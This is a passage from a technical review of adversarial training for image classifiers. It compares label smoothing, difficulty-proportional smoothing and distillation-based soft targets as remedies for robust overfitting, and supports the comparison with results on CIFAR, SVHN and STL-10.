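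The two accounts overlap, because a hard example has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Yu, Han and colleagues found that most of the harm came from examples whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell. Excluding these examples may stop memorisation before it is complete. But if a fixed group of hard images with unsuitable labels were the whole cause, removing the large-loss images beforehand should also have helped.

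Lee and Chung (2026) used a stricter criterion to identify such a group in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks by six methods and attacked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at each network's most robust epoch. They called an image robustly unlearnable if every network of that design misclassified it.

| Network design | Robustly unlearnable images |
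|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

Lee and Chung then replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones. The more they replaced, the more a ResNet-18 overfitted. They attribute this to the limits of the network, since larger networks could learn many of the same images. The larger networks may have memorised some of them, however, because the test used training images.

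Their theory shows that robust overfitting does not require label noise. In it, most images contain a feature that the network can learn, and a few contain a different feature that it cannot represent. Both features predict the correct label and withstand attack. Once the network has learned the first feature, the images that contain it hardly affect the weights. The few remaining images still have a high loss, so training continues until the network fits them by memorising their random background noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise on new images. Under the conditions of the theorem, the robust test error approaches zero if the training set has none of these few images, and is at least about one half if it includes them.

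As in Wei and colleagues' account, the one-hot labels in this model are correct but still do harm. They do harm here because fitting them would require the network to learn more than it can.

### Wrong labels as a cause of vulnerability

A separate line of work asks whether fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable in the first place. Nakkiran's black and white images are a simple example: a ResNet became fragile after memorising 10% wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a general version for two classes. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong at random, and a classifier fits all of them. Choose a region that contains a share $\mu$ of the data, and let $N_c$ be the number of balls with half the attack budget as their radius that cover it. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

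$$m \ge \frac{8N_c}{\mu\eta}\ln\frac{2N_c}{\delta}$$

then, with probability $1-\delta$, an attacker can cause errors on at least a share $\mu/4$ of the data. With this many examples, enough of the densely populated balls contain a wrongly labelled training point, and every correctly classified point in such a ball is within the budget of an error.

The required number of examples is far larger than any real dataset. For MNIST with a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate it at more than $10^{784}$, yet label noise increases vulnerability in experiments with only 50,000 images. Without further assumptions, no theorem could reduce the requirement much. On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy examples and remain robust by confining each error to a tiny region, though real networks seem to spread their errors more widely.

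The harm from label noise also depends on which images are mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels chosen by a majority vote of three annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. A network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the same amount of random noise reduced robustness more. People mostly mislabelled unusual images, which have few others nearby. If the noise in adversarial training is also concentrated on unusual images, a noise rate of 10% could do much less harm than the comparison with random errors suggests.

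Adversarial training resists memorising wrong labels that researchers plant in the data. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. By epoch 100, standard training fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, and accuracy on clean test images had fallen from its peak. Adversarial training fitted far fewer of the wrong labels and showed no obvious overfitting on clean images. Zhu and colleagues explain that perturbed versions of correctly labelled images fill the space around a wrongly labelled one, so the network cannot easily form a separate region for it.

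This resistance has limits. Dong, Xu and colleagues found that TRADES could fit even completely random labels on perturbed images, whereas ordinary adversarial training failed to converge. The resistance also does not rule out the noise that Dong, Liu and Shang describe. Adversarial training is helped to reject a planted label by the conflicting labels of similar images, but an inherited label usually agrees with them, so the same smoothing would reinforce it.

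## Label smoothing with and without adversarial training

If an attack shifts some probability away from an image's original class, a one-hot target gives that class too much probability. The simplest correction is label smoothing, which takes a fixed share of the probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Many image classifiers are already trained this way because smoothing makes them less overconfident and often more accurate on ordinary images.

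### The smoothed target

For $K$ classes, a one-hot target $y_k$ and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the new target is

$$y_k^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled class has a target probability of 0.91 and each of the others has 0.01. Some papers divide $\alpha$ among the other classes only, which gives 0.9 and about 0.011.

A network can never match a one-hot target exactly, because it would need an infinite gap between its logits. Training therefore keeps widening the gap. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the smoothed loss in terms of the margins $M_i$, the differences between the correct logit and each wrong one:

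$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i M_i$$

As the margins grow, the left term falls and the right term rises. They balance when the network's probabilities equal the target. At $\alpha = 0.1$ they do so at a margin of $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, or 4.5, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ at a margin of 0.75. In the networks that Fu and colleagues trained, the logits covered a range of about 20 without smoothing, 5 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

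According to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), smoothing also pulls each image's features close to the final-layer weights of the correct class and makes them equally distant from the weights of every other class. When three classes are plotted together, their features form tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, much as in neural collapse. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, object that this erases the relationships between classes. A car resembles a truck more than a frog, but the smoothed target for an image of a car gives "truck" and "frog" the same probability.

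### Smoothing as a defence on its own

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, tested whether label smoothing could protect a network that never trains on adversarial examples. They tried the even spread and three variants. Adversarial smoothing gives the whole share to the class with the lowest logit, Boltzmann smoothing favours classes with low logits, and second-best smoothing gives the share to the most probable wrong class. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a share of 0.4.

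| Target | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 88.6% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Even smoothing | 89.5% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial smoothing | 88.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 20.5% |
| Boltzmann smoothing | 89.7% | 45.0% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Second-best smoothing | 84.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% | 10.6% |

Both versions of FGSM had a budget of about 13/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed budget, and Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge that more iterations of it would have broken the models. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) made the stronger claim that smoothing combined with Gaussian noise often gives more robustness than adversarial training.

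Goibert and Dohmatob attribute the gains partly to smaller gradients. In a linear approximation, FGSM changes the prediction from class $y$ to class $k$ when

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

where $z_y$ and $z_k$ are the two logits. They treat the numerator as 1, so a smaller gradient in the denominator seems to require a larger perturbation. But smoothing shrinks the numerator as well. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten would make the gradients ten times smaller and leave every decision boundary where it was.

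Their MNIST results are another reason for doubt. With a share of just 0.005, a small convolutional network's accuracy under iterated FGSM rose from 11.4% to 81.7% at a budget of 0.2, and it was still 81.5% at a budget of 0.4. Doubling the budget should make an attack much more effective, so the attack had probably stopped making progress.

Smoothing can produce real robustness in a simple model. Goibert and Dohmatob also studied a linear classifier for two classes of Gaussian data, where an exact formula gives the robust accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. With 10 or 100 features, adversarial smoothing put more weight on the features that best separated the classes, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the one that is optimal for unperturbed data.

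### Why a gradient attack can miss nearby errors

Fu and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.9$, which made the target 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each other class. The network classified 94.74% of clean images correctly and about 75% under 20-step PGD, far more than an adversarially trained network. Other attacks with the same budget of 8/255 gave very different results.

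| Attack | Smoothed network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, a new target class at each of 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step size (APGD) | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The smoothed network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.15%. For almost every image, some perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it, but ordinary PGD failed to find one for most images.

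PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does not stop it by itself. But smoothing can make the logits nearly flat around an image, and slight bumps then determine the sign. Suppose an attacker can change an input by up to 8 in either direction and the correct logit leads by 0.75. To the right, the lead dips to 0.70 at a distance of 2 and then rises again. To the left, it rises to 0.77 at a distance of 1, then falls to zero at a distance of 5. An attack that follows the slope from the original input moves right and gets stuck in the dip. One that starts 3 to the left keeps moving left until the model misclassifies the input. An attack with a large enough step could also get past the bump.

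The results of Fu and colleagues are consistent with this. Ten large steps fooled more images than 20 small ones, and even the single step of FGSM did better than the 20. More steps normally make an attack stronger, so this reversal is a warning sign. Accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack limited by the $\ell_2$ norm was also 37.83% when the attack started from the original image but only 8.49% when it started from a black one.

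Another test is to attack the defended network with perturbations computed on a different network, which do not depend on the defended network's gradients. When Fu and colleagues transferred PGD examples from a network with standard training, the smoothed network's accuracy was 8.15%, compared with 85.15% for the adversarially trained one. The gradient-free attack in AutoAttack does not depend on the defended network's gradients either.

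Lower attack success is also weak evidence that a smoothed target is closer to the truth. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) reports that negative smoothing can reduce attack success more than positive smoothing. With ten classes and $\alpha = -0.1$, the target is 1.09 for the labelled class and −0.01 for each of the others, which are not valid probabilities.

### An even spread inside adversarial training

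In adversarial training, the smoothed target replaces the one-hot inherited label on each perturbed image. Whether the smoothed target describes the image better depends on which classes gained the probability that the original class lost. Suppose an attack moves a cat image's features toward the dog mean, and the true label distribution shifts the same way, to, say, 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog. With ten classes, the one-hot target is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from this distribution, and the smoothed target with $\alpha = 0.1$ is at 0.09. Smoothing lowers the probability of "cat" by about the right amount but gives most of that probability to the wrong classes. No value of $\alpha$ reduces the distance below about 0.089.

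The measured benefit is small too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 1,000 steps and ten restarts. When the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, accuracy rose from 52.31% without smoothing to 52.92% at $\alpha = 0.2$. When it used a loss based on the margin between logits, which fooled more images, accuracy rose from 50.55% to 50.90% and then fell to 50.44% at $\alpha = 0.4$.

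Smoothing did not help even where some labels were known to be unreliable. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added images labelled by a classifier to the training set. It smoothed only those labels, to counteract the classifier's mistakes, and robustness got worse. A classifier tends to confuse similar classes, so spreading probability evenly across classes may have matched its errors poorly too.

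### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the amount of smoothing should vary by image. They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified its unperturbed version during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images from adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%.

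The hard images were still useful for standard training. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while adversarial training on the easiest gave 39.56%.

Robust accuracy rose when Lee and colleagues smoothed the labels of only the hardest images and fell when they smoothed the labels of only the easiest. Smoothing all labels equally therefore combines a gain with a loss. Choosing a cutoff between hard and easy images is difficult because the best one varies with the perturbation budget and probably with the dataset.

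They derived a graded rule from a linear model with two classes. Each training image $i$ has a robust feature of strength $r_i$ and a memorisation feature of strength $m_i$, which withstands attack on that training image but not on new ones. Hard images have a low $r_i$ and a high $m_i$. If the target gives probability $\lambda_i$ to the correct class and $1-\lambda_i$ to the other, the two parts pull the weights in opposite directions, and the image's influence shrinks by a factor of $2\lambda_i - 1$. Before the weights are scaled to length 1, the robust feature's weight exceeds the memorisation feature's weight by an amount proportional to

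$$\sum_i (2\lambda_i - 1)(r_i - m_i)$$

Lee and colleagues conclude that the best $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $r_i$, so harder images need more smoothing. The expression supports smoothing harder images more, but not in proportion to $r_i$. It is linear in each $\lambda_i$, which can range from 0.5 to 1, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. An image with $r_i = 0.6$ and $m_i = 0.4$ should have no smoothing, and one with $r_i = 0.4$ and $m_i = 0.6$ should have $\lambda_i = 0.5$, which removes its influence. Proportional smoothing would require a further constraint, such as a fixed sum of the squared $\lambda_i$.

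In practice, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) scales the difficulty scores to a range from 0 to 1 and sets

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda_{\min})\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the scaled score. The remaining probability goes evenly to the other classes. With $\lambda_{\min} = 0.5$ and ten classes, the easiest image keeps its one-hot target, an image with a score of 0.5 has 0.75 for its labelled class, and the hardest has 0.5.

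Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with plain smoothing of about the same average strength and with removing the hardest 10% of images. They trained a wide ResNet with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with Adaptive Auto Attack, which adapts its starting points and was the strongest attack in their main comparison. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 is a small set of larger photographs.

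| Dataset and training method | One-hot | Hardest removed | Plain smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 29.01% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
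| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46% | 47.79% | 46.37% | 49.05% |
| STL-10, adversarial training | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16% | 34.91% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

Plain smoothing lowered robust accuracy in four of the eight comparisons, while DPLS raised it in all eight, usually by one to three percentage points. DPLS helped less when combined with other improvements. With a million synthetic training images, for example, it raised accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%.

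The largest gain was for adversarial training on SVHN. Under PGD, DPLS appeared to raise accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53%, but the stronger attack reduced the gain from almost 24 points to 6.8. This shows that misleading gradients can occur with adversarial training.

### Correct labels and softer targets

DPLS might work because it corrects wrong labels, or because it stops the network from memorising images that it cannot learn robustly. In one control, Lee and colleagues kept the one-hot targets and gave hard images less weight in the loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.20%, compared with 54.03% for DPLS. More than 60% of the gain from DPLS therefore did not require changing any label. With TRADES, the share was about 70%.

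Very strong smoothing also worked. At $\lambda_{\min} = 0.1$, the hardest image has a target of 0.1 for each of the ten classes, as if it were equally likely to show a cat, a ship or a truck. Robust accuracy was still 53.92% with adversarial training and 55.38% with TRADES, the highest of the TRADES settings tested. Few photographs are that ambiguous, so these targets probably do not describe the images accurately.

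The correct labels of hard images seem to contribute little to robustness. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy at the end of training fell only slightly, from 46.07% to 45.67%. Leaving the images out raised it to 48.81%.

In the theory of Dong, Liu and Shang, perturbations cause the label noise, so correcting it should matter less when perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, DPLS added 2.2 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 2.1 at 4/255 and 1.5 at 2/255. But as a share of the remaining errors, the gain rose from about 5% to 9% as the budget shrank. Some hard images may have been ambiguous or mislabelled before any attack. DPLS could partly correct for this because it measures difficulty on unperturbed images.

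Theory allows for both explanations. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, show that smoothing helps when some training labels are wrong, and predict how much smoothing works best. But smoothing also helps in the three-class model of Wei and colleagues, where every label is correct. Smoothed targets train the network to give other classes some score, so using features shared between classes, such as wheels, adds less to the loss. Wei and colleagues prove that the network then gives these features more weight, and keeps using them at perturbation budgets where a network trained on one-hot labels would drop them.

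Some results favour smoothing the labels of hard classes less than those of easy ones, the opposite of DPLS but applied to whole classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a uniform smoothing factor of 0.2 with factors of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. In a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the class-wise factors raised accuracy under PGD from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the two hardest classes. The average over all classes barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%. A hard class contains many easy images, so this finding and the one for DPLS can both be true. But if the labels of hard classes were especially unreliable, smoothing them less should have reduced accuracy on those classes.

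## Soft targets taken from a model's own predictions

Label smoothing gives "dog" and "truck" the same probability on every picture of a cat. A trained network's predictions vary from image to image and usually give similar classes more probability than unrelated ones. Several methods therefore mix these predictions into the targets for adversarial training, to bring the targets closer to the true label distribution of each perturbed image.

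### The interpolated target

The general form is

$$q = \lambda\, f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

where $y$ is the one-hot inherited label and $\lambda$ is the weight on the prediction $f(x';T)$. The temperature $T$ divides the logits $z_j$ before the network converts them into probabilities:

$$f(x';T)_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. Suppose a network's logits for a perturbed image of a cat are 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "frog".

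| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at $T = 1$ | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Prediction at $T = 2$ | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Target with $T = 2$, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.637 | 0.265 | 0.098 |

At an extremely high temperature the prediction becomes even, and the target turns into ordinary label smoothing with $\alpha = \lambda$.

The one-hot part matters most when the network is wrong. If the logits for "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the same settings give a target of 0.465 for "cat" and 0.437 for "dog", so the inherited class, "cat", still narrowly leads. With $\lambda = 0.9$, "dog" would lead by 0.492 to 0.398.

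### When temperature and interpolation help

Dong, Liu and Shang, who argued that inherited labels are noisy, proved one result about each part of the formula. The first is that, for a correctly classified example, some temperature brings the prediction at least as close to $P(Y' \mid x')$ in total variation distance as it was before. As stated, this is trivially true, because $T = 1$ leaves the prediction unchanged.

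More usefully, the proof shows that some temperature brings the soft target within $1 - p^*$ of the true label distribution, where $p^*$ is the true probability of the model's top class. As the temperature rises from near zero, the model's probability for that class falls from 1 toward $1/K$, so at some temperature it equals $p^*$. The two distributions can then differ only in how they divide the remaining $1 - p^*$ among the other classes. A one-hot target is always at least $1 - p^*$ from the true distribution.

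If the true distribution in the example is 0.6 cat, 0.35 dog and 0.05 frog, the one-hot label is 0.4 away from it and the unscaled prediction is 0.105 away. A temperature of about 1.55 gives "cat" exactly 0.6 and reduces the distance to 0.036. Matching the top class's probability does not always improve on the unscaled prediction, because raising the temperature also moves probability to classes whose true probability may be no higher than predicted.

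The second result covers misclassified examples whose inherited class has a true probability of at least one half. It is also trivial as stated, at $\lambda = 1$, but its proof gives a specific weight,

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - p^*}{1 - f^*}$$

where $f^*$ is the prediction's probability for the inherited class. This choice gives that class its true probability and never increases the distance. In the example with "cat" and "dog" exchanged and $T = 2$, the weight is 0.60, and the distance falls from 0.27 to 0.02.

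### Choosing the two settings

Both proofs use the true distribution to find the right setting, and nobody knows it for a photograph. Dong, Liu and Shang therefore chose a single $T$ and $\lambda$ for the whole dataset. They attacked a validation set (images held back from training) and minimised

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[\log q_{y'}(x')\big]$$

This loss is smallest when the probabilities in $q$ match how often each label occurs. But a target that contains the correct one-hot label would score perfectly at $\lambda = 0$, so for the validation images the one-hot part was replaced with an overfitted network's prediction, which can be wrong. That network was taken from the end of adversarial training.

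The validation images also have inherited labels, so the procedure estimates how likely the inherited label is given the perturbed image, not which classes people would see in it. That is a sensible aim for robust accuracy, which measures agreement with the same labels, but the procedure cannot show that those labels are wrong.

Dong, Liu and Shang tested whether one pair of settings could suit every image. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes in known proportions and labelled each blend with only one of its classes. The best temperature for individual images was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, a range they considered narrow enough. But for logits of 3, 2 and 0, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the probability of the top class from 0.88 to 0.61.

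The full method, KD-AT-Auto, first trains one network adversarially and then uses its predictions as targets for a second network of the same design. This is a form of distillation, and the first network is called the teacher. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 variant at its most robust checkpoint and its last checkpoint. The fixed settings come from an earlier distillation method.

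| Dataset | Targets | $T$ | $\lambda$ | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | – | – | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed settings | 2 | 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | KD-AT-Auto | 1.47 | 0.80 | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | – | – | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed settings | 2 | 0.5 | 25.77% | 23.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | KD-AT-Auto | 1.53 | 0.83 | 26.36% | 26.24% |

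These results date from 2021–22 and are far below those of today's leading networks. On CIFAR-10, the corrected targets almost eliminated robust overfitting and added 7.4 points at the last checkpoint, but only 1.7 at the best checkpoint. Early stopping alone gives most of the 7.4-point gain.

The gain does not seem to come from misleading gradients, since accuracy at the last checkpoint also rose under the gradient-free Square Attack, from 48.90% to 55.17%. With TRADES, accuracy at the best checkpoint rose only slightly, from 48.50% to 48.75%.

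### Targets that change during training

Training a separate teacher roughly doubles the computation. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) avoids this by keeping a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the original's. At each step, the copy's new weights are 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current network's, so they mostly reflect the last 200 steps, about half a pass through CIFAR-10.

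In their method, ADR, the copy predicts from the unperturbed image. The resulting target is used for every perturbation of that image, both in the attack and in training. Because the copy is unreliable early in training, ADR at first makes its predictions softer and gives them less weight. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 while $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

ADR also adjusts the weight $\lambda$ for each image. If the copy predicts the wrong class, ADR lowers $\lambda$ by the gap between the copy's probabilities for that class and the correct one. In the example where "dog" leads "cat" by 0.547 to 0.331, a weight of 0.95 drops to about 0.73, and the target becomes 0.51 cat and 0.40 dog. This rule always leaves the correct class with the highest probability.

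Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, average the network's predictions instead of its weights. Their method, self-guided label refinement (SGLR), mixes the predictions on the clean and perturbed images and adds the result to a running average:

$$\tilde p_t = \alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\big(c\, f(x) + (1-c)\, f(x')\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes and $c$ is the share of the clean prediction. The target gives $\tilde p_t$ a constant weight throughout training. Of the weights that Yu, Li and colleagues compared, 0.2 gave the highest robust accuracy at all three temperatures they tried.

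SGLR averages the network's predictions over the course of training because late predictions are overconfident. Calibration error is the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Under PGD attack, it rose from 0.18 at the best checkpoint to 0.43 at the last in ordinary adversarial training. With SGLR, it was 0.11 at the best checkpoint and 0.10 at the last.

Both papers tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best checkpoint and then at the last.

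| Method | Dataset | One-hot targets | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | CIFAR-10 | 48.81%, 43.19% | 50.38%, 47.18% |
| ADR | CIFAR-100 | 24.95%, 19.66% | 26.87%, 24.23% |
| SGLR | CIFAR-10 | 47.7%, 40.2% | 51.2%, 50.2% |
| SGLR | CIFAR-100 | 22.7%, 18.1% | 27.5%, 26.7% |

SGLR shows larger gains than ADR, but it started from weaker baselines. ADR still lost 3.2 points to overfitting on CIFAR-10. The weight on the model's own prediction ranges from about 0.2 in SGLR's best setting to 0.95 late in ADR, so the two methods are unlikely to recover the same true distribution.

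Some of ADR's benefit comes from averaging the weights. With averaged weights, a network trained on one-hot targets reached 49.93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.85% for one trained with ADR. For a wide ResNet, the figures were 53.97% and 54.10%, so the soft targets added only 0.13 percentage points.

### Predictions from a network with standard training

The teacher does not have to be robust. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use a standard network's prediction on the clean image as the target for its perturbed version. They argue that a standard network learns features that adversarial training misses.

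Suppose most pictures of a class show two useful features but some show only one. Once a network has learned the first feature, learning the second helps with pictures that show only the second. But a newly learned feature is easy to attack, so it also adds errors on pictures the network already classified correctly. In Zhou and Pei's worked example, the harm is more than three times the benefit, so adversarial training doesn't push the network to learn the second feature.

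Earlier papers disagreed about whether standard teachers help. Zhou and Pei ran five existing methods with such teachers on CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the methods raised accuracy under PGD by 1.4 to 3.8 points for a wide ResNet but lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points for the smaller ResNet-18. Zhou and Pei suggest that the standard network's predictions are too difficult for a small network to learn.

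Their own method starts from the standard network's weights and softens its predictions, which makes the task easier. A standard network is often so confident that its prediction is close to one-hot. If two classes have logits 10 apart, the class with the higher logit has a probability of 0.99995 at temperature $T = 1$ but 0.88 at $T = 5$. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 53.40% to 56.81%.

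Under AutoAttack, the method reached 51.87% accuracy, compared with 48.72% for TRADES, which also has a loss term that keeps clean and perturbed predictions close. Removing the standard network's predictions from the loss lowered accuracy under PGD by about 1.5 points, so they account for only part of the improvement.

### Different temperatures for different classes

Zhao and colleagues, whose smoothing experiment favoured sharper labels for hard classes, built the same idea into distillation from a larger robust network. After each pass through the data, their method updates the teacher's temperature for each class $k$:

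$$T_k \leftarrow T_k - \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_i |R_i - \bar R|}$$

$R_k$ is the trained network's average loss on class $k$, $\bar R$ is the mean over all classes, and $\eta$ is the step size. A class with above-average loss gets a lower temperature, which makes its target sharper.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on its worst class from 25.5% with the distillation method it extends to 31.0%. Average accuracy fell from 51.25% to 50.25%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, and average accuracy again fell by about one point.

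Here the temperature controls how strongly the network learns each class, not how well the target describes an image. A hard class therefore gets sharper targets even if its perturbed images are ambiguous.

### Estimating labels with the network that learned them

Every robust teacher described here learned from inherited labels, the same labels that its predictions are supposed to correct. In the simplest case, its predictions add no information at all. Cross-entropy training changes the logits in proportion to the difference between the prediction $f$ and the target $q$. If $q$ contains the network's own current prediction on the same input at $T = 1$, that difference is

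$$f - \big(\lambda f + (1-\lambda) y\big) = (1-\lambda)(f - y)$$

This is the one-hot update multiplied by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, every perturbed cat image still pushes the network toward predicting "cat" with full confidence, but a fifth as strongly. Any new information must come from another source, such as an earlier or separately trained network or the unperturbed image. Raising the temperature also changes the target, but only by reshaping the same prediction.

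Soft targets from an independent teacher can still contain its mistakes. If an attack makes the teacher predict "dog" on a picture that people clearly see as a cat, the target represents this error as ambiguity in the picture. Fitting $T$ and $\lambda$ on a validation set does not solve the problem because, as Dong, Liu and Shang acknowledge, it improves the targets for the dataset as a whole but not image by image.

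Lee and Chung found that robust overfitting decreased when a network learned from the best checkpoint of an earlier run of the same design. Overfitting became worse than with no teacher when the network learned from the last, overfitted checkpoint.

### Why soft targets help

If the benefit comes from reducing label noise, targets closer to $P(Y' \mid x')$ should work better. In Dong, Liu and Shang's experiments, the settings with the lowest validation loss also gave the least overfitting. But ADR and the method of Zhou and Pei base their targets on predictions for the clean image, so the targets cannot reflect how a particular perturbation changed it. This may matter little for ADR, since robust networks give similar outputs for the clean and perturbed images.

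Deliberately adding wrong labels can also help. *NoiLIn* (2021) reports that this reduces robust overfitting, but acknowledges that it cannot fully explain why. Random errors may act like label smoothing. If each training step replaced 10% of the labels with a random other class, the average target would be 0.9 for the original class, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the others. The result contradicts the idea that every wrong label does harm, but it is compatible with the idea that a softer average target is more accurate.

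Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to features shared between classes, such as wheels, which one-hot targets discourage. Their measure of these features fell sharply between the best and last checkpoints in ordinary adversarial training but barely changed with distillation. However, any method that prevents overfitting might preserve shared features as a side effect, so the comparison does not show that these features cause the improvement.

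Soft targets may also work as plain regularisation, by stopping the network from becoming certain about images it can only memorise. Lee and colleagues found that robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit its hardest training images, while accuracy on the easiest ones stayed the same. Their earlier control, which gave hard images less weight without changing their labels, also supports this explanation.

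Lee and Chung's theory also supports regularisation. They compare two robust teachers that differ only on images containing a feature the student cannot represent. The student memorises the background noise in these images if the teacher confidently gives the correct label, but not if the teacher is uncertain, even though the confident teacher's targets are more accurate. In their experiments with real images, the teacher's uncertainty on such images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) likewise traces robust overfitting to overconfident teachers.

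The evidence on combining soft targets with other regularisers is mixed. Dong, Liu and Shang added weight averaging and a second, standard teacher to distillation. Fitting $T$ and $\lambda$ then made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at the last checkpoint was 49.89% with fixed settings and 50.05% with fitted ones. On SVHN, the fitted settings raised accuracy from 46.46% to 50.09%.

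The choice of which classes receive the probability does seem to matter. Yu, Li and colleagues compared SGLR with label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.2$. SGLR reached 51.2% at its best checkpoint and 50.2% at its last, while label smoothing reached 48.4% and 44.6%. But SGLR also varies the softness from image to image and averages predictions over time, so the difference may not come from the choice of classes.

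A cleaner control would keep each image's target probability for the inherited class and shuffle the remaining probabilities among the other classes. The targets would be as soft as before but no longer contain information about similarity. If robustness stayed the same, regularisation alone could explain the benefit. If it fell, the information about other classes would matter, either because it describes the images more accurately or because it preserves shared features.

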